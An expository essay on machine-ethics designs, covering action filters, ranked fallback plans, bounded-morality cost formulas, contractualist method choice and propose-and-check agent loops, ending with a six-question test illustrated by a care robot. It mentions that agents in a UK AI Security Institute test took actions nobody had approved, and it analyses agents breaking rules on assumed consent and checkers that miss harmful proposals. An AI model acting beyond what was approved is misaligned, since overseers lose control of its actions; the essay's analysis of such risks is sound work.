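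Steps 4 and 5 search through a list in the ordinary way, but the list holds only weapons and positions, and most of the moral reasoning happens before the search starts. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis calls designs like this constraint-based, because one part of the system handles ethics and restricts the rest. In what she calls a global system, every decision is an ethical decision. The care robot's table is global, since it compares charging the battery and reminding the patient on the same scale.

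A filter shortens any later search. If rules exclude 5 of 20 basic actions, the number of possible sets of actions falls from 1,048,575 to 32,767. But a filter can only remove actions. Blocking the plan to hide the tablet in yoghurt would not lead the robot to ask the patient why she refuses it. A filter also needs a safe action to fall back on. Not firing is usually a safe option for a weapon, but a care robot that does nothing may leave a patient on the floor.

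Later governors tried to fix some of this. Dennis describes one that ran on a real robot and could generate its own alternatives, and another with separate parts for safety, privacy, dignity and politeness, and an arbiter to settle conflicts between them. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that his group had also developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

Filters can also block the action a builder wants. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that they programmed with the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to something good. When there is a fire at night, the home can turn on the lights and tell people to leave, but they will leave only if they can see. The programmers gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed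 the lights to get out safely, so the electricity use counted as a bad means to a good end. The filter ruled out the plan, so the home did not evacuate people.

An ordinary sum would have given 10 − 1 = 9, and the house would have been evacuated. Dennis and Fisher missed the problem themselves, and they think many people asked to approve the rules and numbers would have missed it too. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a further effect of the lights being on. The bad effect is then no longer on the causal path to safety, so the plan passes. The repair is sensible, but the lights, the fire and the people are the same in both versions, so the decision to evacuate depends on how a programmer drew the chain of causes.

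### Prepared plans, with ethics as a fallback

Pilots don't weigh moral theories on a routine flight. They follow the rules of the air, and depart from them if that is the only way to save lives. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, built a program called Ethan that controls a simulated unmanned aircraft in a similar way:

1. Follow stored plans, which the programmers assume are ethical because they comply with the rules of the air.
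2. Notice when no stored plan applies, or when the aircraft has tried one and it hasn't worked.
3. Ask a separate planner for new plans, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate.
4. Choose the plan whose most serious violation is the least serious. If plans tie, choose the one with fewer violations at that level, and if they still tie, compare the next level down.

In one test, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, and a staff member has strayed onto the ground to the right. A higher rank means a worse violation.

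| Route | Concerns it might violate |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), damage to runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

Ethan turns left. In a second test, it runs low on fuel and finds no safe place to land. A field with people in it is the worst choice. Landing on an empty road or in a field with power lines could damage important infrastructure, but in the field with power lines the aircraft might also hit objects on the ground, so Ethan lands on the road.

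Because the program chooses among a few labelled plans, a computer can check its choices exhaustively. Dennis and colleagues did this with model checking, which explores every possible run of a model of the program. They applied it to a third test, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or disappear at any moment, and each avoidance plan may work or fail. The model checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds to verify each property. It showed that whenever Ethan violates a concern, every plan it hasn't yet tried violates one at least as serious. A later article by the same team, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), qualifies this guarantee by saying that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

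The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the ranking is correct. In the conference paper, the program listing for the brake failure numbers the concerns in the opposite order from the text, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. This is probably a slip, since the listing for the head-on aircraft follows the text. But a program that combined those numbers with the rule in step 4 would drive into the manned aircraft, and one could still prove that it always obeys its ranking.

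Dennis and Fisher therefore also recommend that people decide the right answer for particular scenarios beforehand and test whether the machine reaches it. They checked, for example, whether the smart home always evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day. This kind of check would also catch a reversed ranking.

Ethan checks only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how severe or likely the violation would be. It therefore ranks a one-in-a-million risk of hitting a person as worse than the certain loss of the aircraft. This keeps the program simple enough to verify, but in a care robot it would cause the same problem as an infinite penalty.

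Another weakness of the fallback is that something must trigger it. An aircraft can detect that its brakes have failed. But the care robot's stored plan after a refusal might be to remind the patient in an hour. That plan still applies the night before a blood test, so the robot would never start to reason about whether to use it. Dennis lists how to get the information needed to begin ethical reasoning as an open question.

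*Formal Raising* (2026) treats verified plan selection as one of its forerunners and proposes checking ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, not only when the system chooses a plan. Under this proposal, builders can also set priorities between rules, and the system explains how it resolved a conflict.

### Matching the effort to the decision

A robot could also think briefly about small decisions and at length about serious ones. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, a paper for a January 2026 workshop, set out the trade-off mathematically. They measure moral reasoning in two dimensions. Breadth, b, is the number of people or groups that the machine represents separately, plus the number of direct influences between them. Depth, H, is how many steps ahead it looks. Their simplified cost formula is:

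cost = αb + βbH^p

Here α is the cost of storing each item, β is the cost of simulating it, and p, which is at least 1, sets how fast the cost rises with depth. If all three equal 1, the cost is b(1 + H). With a budget of 60, the care robot could choose among these:

| What the robot represents | Breadth | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The patient, the nurse and one link between them | 3 | 19 |
| The patient, the nurse, the daughter and three links | 6 | 9 |
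| Ten people and ten links | 20 | 2 |

The formula leaves out the cost of comparing plans, which can grow exponentially, so a real robot might afford much less.

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the two limits with a simulated social network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. The score falls as views become more extreme and as linked people disagree more. Sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly.

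| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A program that looks only two steps ahead sanctions all three people, because the backlash hasn't built up by then. With no limit on how far ahead it looks, that choice is worse by about 0.32.

Too little breadth leads to the same mistake in a different way. If the program stores the extremists and the connector as one group, it can't sanction the extremists alone. That better option is missing from its list, and looking further ahead won't add it. A care robot that stores the patient's relatives as "family" has the same problem, because it can message only all of them or none, even if the patient trusts only her daughter.

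On this account, moral theories are different ways of using limited resources. Utilitarians consider many people at moderate depth. Contractualists, who ask whether an action can be justified to each person it affects, consider fewer people in greater depth. A virtuous person relies on trained habits and doesn't look ahead at all. Kanwal and colleagues call these sketches caricatures, and point out that considering more people and looking further ahead adds more rules to satisfy, until perhaps no plan satisfies them all.

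The framework explains why a robot might need to reason differently in different situations, but it still needs the list. It assumes a finite set of actions, known values, a known model of how the world changes, and an exact search within the breadth and depth the machine has chosen. The machine must choose that breadth and depth before it reasons, when it may not yet know how much is at stake. Apart from the simulated network, Kanwal and colleagues don't test the framework on a working system.

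Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, come closer to something a builder could use. Their ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach in a fair negotiation with full information. Since a machine can rarely find that out, it should choose among cheaper substitutes, such as following a stored rule, asking what would happen if everyone did the same, or simulating the negotiation. Sometimes it should bring the real people together. The machine picks the method that gives the highest value of:

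expected (product of each person's gain) − cost of using the method

Each person's gain is how much better off they are than without an agreement. Suppose one arrangement gives the patient 3 points and the nurse 1, and another gives each of them 2. Both sums are 4, but the products are 3 and 4, so the formula ranks the even split higher. The product also avoids one of the problems with Jeremy's sums. Doubling all the nurse's points doubles both products and keeps their order the same, so nobody has to decide how many of her points equal one of the patient's.

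But subtracting a cost brings this problem back, because doubling the products can make an expensive method seem worthwhile. The product also makes sense only if nobody loses. Two people who each lose 2 points have a product of −2 × −2 = 4, the same as two people who each gain 2. Before using the formula, a builder would have to remove any arrangement that leaves someone worse off.

Levine and colleagues tested a simple version by prompting four language models with 240 invented decisions that an AI agent might face. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule and simulating a negotiation give the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. In one type of case, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach.

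| Instruction to the model | Easy cases | Hard cases | Text generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | Nearly perfect | Noticeably worse | Very little |
| Apply the relevant rules | Nearly perfect | Poor | Little |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Choose rules or negotiation first | Nearly perfect | In between | In between |

The models that chose their own method mostly used rules for easy cases and negotiated more often for hard ones. The instruction seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, most.

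This is good evidence that a model can vary its effort when told to, but weaker evidence that the extra effort leads to better moral decisions. Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what a negotiation would produce, so a model told to simulate a negotiation was following the method behind the answer key. They acknowledge that future tests need a wider, more representative range of cases.

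Letting an agent break rules because it believes the owner would agree is also risky. Suppose opening the file does 5 points of good if the collaborator would have consented and 50 points of harm if not. If p is the probability of consent, the agent should open the file only when 5p is greater than 50(1 − p), which means p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. An agent that is often overconfident about what people would accept should keep to the rule.

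### A few proposals and a check

Most language-model agents never have an action set in the sense used here. They work in a loop:

1. Read the request, and any records or earlier results.
2. Write one proposed action, or a few.
3. Check each proposal against rules. The same model can do this, or a second model, or an ordinary program.
4. Revise or drop the proposals that fail.
5. Carry out one of the rest, read the result and start again.

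Arkin's governor was already a version of this, since one part of the drone proposed an attack and another checked it. Now the proposal can be almost anything a model can write, and the rules can be in ordinary language.

Developers also use the same steps in training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the rewritten versions. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason through written policies before it answers. Levine and colleagues say that this reasoning makes answers more helpful and less harmful but takes more computing. They also suggest a supervising program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, because checking one rule usually takes less work than evaluating all the consequences.

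Choi and colleagues' results suggest that models can propose good alternatives, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that picking the highest-scoring of many answers can backfire. Neither experiment involved an agent whose actions affected anyone. The UK AI Security Institute's security test did involve such agents, and they took actions that nobody had approved.

The loop's safety depends heavily on the check. Suppose one proposal in 100 would do serious harm and the checker misses one harmful proposal in ten. Then one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and gets through, and an agent that takes 200 actions a day has about an 18% chance of doing serious harm each day. A second checker that also misses one in ten would reduce this to about 2%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. Two models with similar training may well miss the same harmful proposals, in which case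 the second adds little protection.

Checking each action separately can also miss a harmful combination. Telling a neighbour that the patient goes to bed at nine might pass, and so might telling him later where she keeps the spare key. The checker needs the earlier messages as well as the new one.

A builder who chooses this design gives up any guarantee that the action taken was the best available, or even the best the model could have proposed. An auditor also has no table showing why the agent rejected the alternatives, because the agent may never have considered any. But the agent can respond to situations nobody foresaw. For example, a care robot of this kind might well ask the patient about her refusal.

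Anthropic's constitution for Claude suggests a similar combination of open-ended judgement for most decisions and a few absolute prohibitions that filter out the worst actions. A filter made only of prohibitions always leaves a system the option of refusing to act, which satisfies all of them at once. The care robot had no option because one of its three rules required it to do something about a missed dose. But refusing can also harm people, so the system still needs good judgement.

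### A test for a proposed list-and-pick machine

A machine that lists its options, scores them and picks one can still be the right design for a limited job. Before approving one, a builder or regulator could ask six questions, each worded so that "yes" favours the design.

1. **Is the action set closed?** An engineer should be able to print every command the machine can send. If the machine can write new commands, the winning score only identifies the best action that happened to be on the list.
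2. **Is it small?** The count should include plans as well as single actions, and someone should be able to check all of them.
3. **Are the effects short-lived and testable?** The builder should be able to see how each action turns out without hurting anyone.
4. **Do people agree on the values?** The patient, the carers and the prescriber can each rank pairs of outcomes before they see the machine's scores. Frequent disagreement means that the machine would be taking a side.
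5. **Do others behave the same way whatever the machine does?** If people or other machines adapt to it, records from before its arrival become a poor guide.
6. **Can a person add an option?** Someone who sees a better action should be able to put it on the list, or stop the machine, before it acts.

If every answer is "yes", the machine can use the full list. If the answers are mixed, the builder can divide the job and keep the list for the part that passes. If the answers to the first three questions are "no", the machine needs a different design, because nobody can check its list or safely find out what the listed actions do.

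| Question | Dispenser with three responses | Care robot | Assistant with open internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed action set | Yes | Only if its commands are fixed | No |
| Small | Yes | Yes, with short plans | No |
| Short-lived, testable effects | Yes | For reminders, but not for calls | No |
| Agreed values | Mostly | In part | No |
| Others don't adapt | Mostly | No | No |
| A person can add an option | Yes | If somebody is there in time | Rarely |
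| Result | Passes | Passes in part | Fails |

The dispenser can release a dose, withhold it or alert a pharmacist. Suppose it tracks whether a dose is due, late or not due, whether the patient has pressed the button, and whether the number of tablets matches its records. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 situations and 36 pairs of situation and response. A pharmacist can read through all 36, and the builder can test them with dummy tablets. People may disagree about how late is too late, but the prescriber can settle that for each medicine. The patient may learn to press the button more often, but this doesn't make a dose due. A fourth response, such as playing a message, would add only 12 pairs to check.

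A builder who has checked all 12 situations could store the right response to each and leave out the scoring. The machine would then be implicitly ethical in Moor's sense, and easier to inspect. But the list of situations might miss some dangers. For example, a patient who saves up tablets and takes them together is in danger, but none of the 12 situations covers this, so somebody still has to look for signs of it.

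The full list is good enough for part of the care robot's work. Choosing when to give a reminder is a small problem with a fixed set of commands. The effects usually appear within the hour, and the main harm from a mistake is some annoyance, so the builder can try different times and compare the results. The patient may start to ignore or resent the reminders, so the builder should repeat the comparison every few months.

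The list is less suited to deciding when to call the nurse or message the daughter. A call might solve the patient's problem for months or contribute to a move into a nursing home, and a short trial would not reveal either outcome. The patient and her daughter may also disagree about how much the patient's privacy matters. It would be better to agree on rules for these actions with the patient beforehand. For example, the robot could tell the nurse after two refusals in a row and never contact the daughter without permission. It would then use the list to time its reminders and follow the agreed rules for everything that involves other people.

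The builder also has to find out whether the robot's menu is missing anything. Suppose nurses review 100 evenings and never suggest an action that the robot lacked. A menu that was inadequate on 3% of evenings, or about 11 a year, would still have about a 5% chance of passing this review, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A button that lets the patient call a person directly would help on those evenings, because it doesn't depend on the robot's menu.

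The assistant with open internet access fails on every question, and a better value function wouldn't change this. It can write any message, fill in any form and run new programs, so there is no fixed list of its options. Messages can spread and payments can be irreversible, so a test on the real internet may do the harm it is meant to detect. The people it deals with want different things, and websites, sellers and other agents may change their behaviour to exploit it. It may also take many actions before its user reads about the first.

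Such an assistant needs filters on what it can do, checks on what it proposes, and a person's approval for anything that can't be undone. Alternatively, the builder can give it a smaller job, such as choosing one of four approved letters and showing it to the nurse, who decides whether to send it. Its action set is then closed and small, its mistakes are easy to reverse, and the nurse can write a different letter if none of the four fits. With this smaller job, the assistant could pass the test using the same language model, but it could no longer do other useful things, such as booking the patient a taxi.
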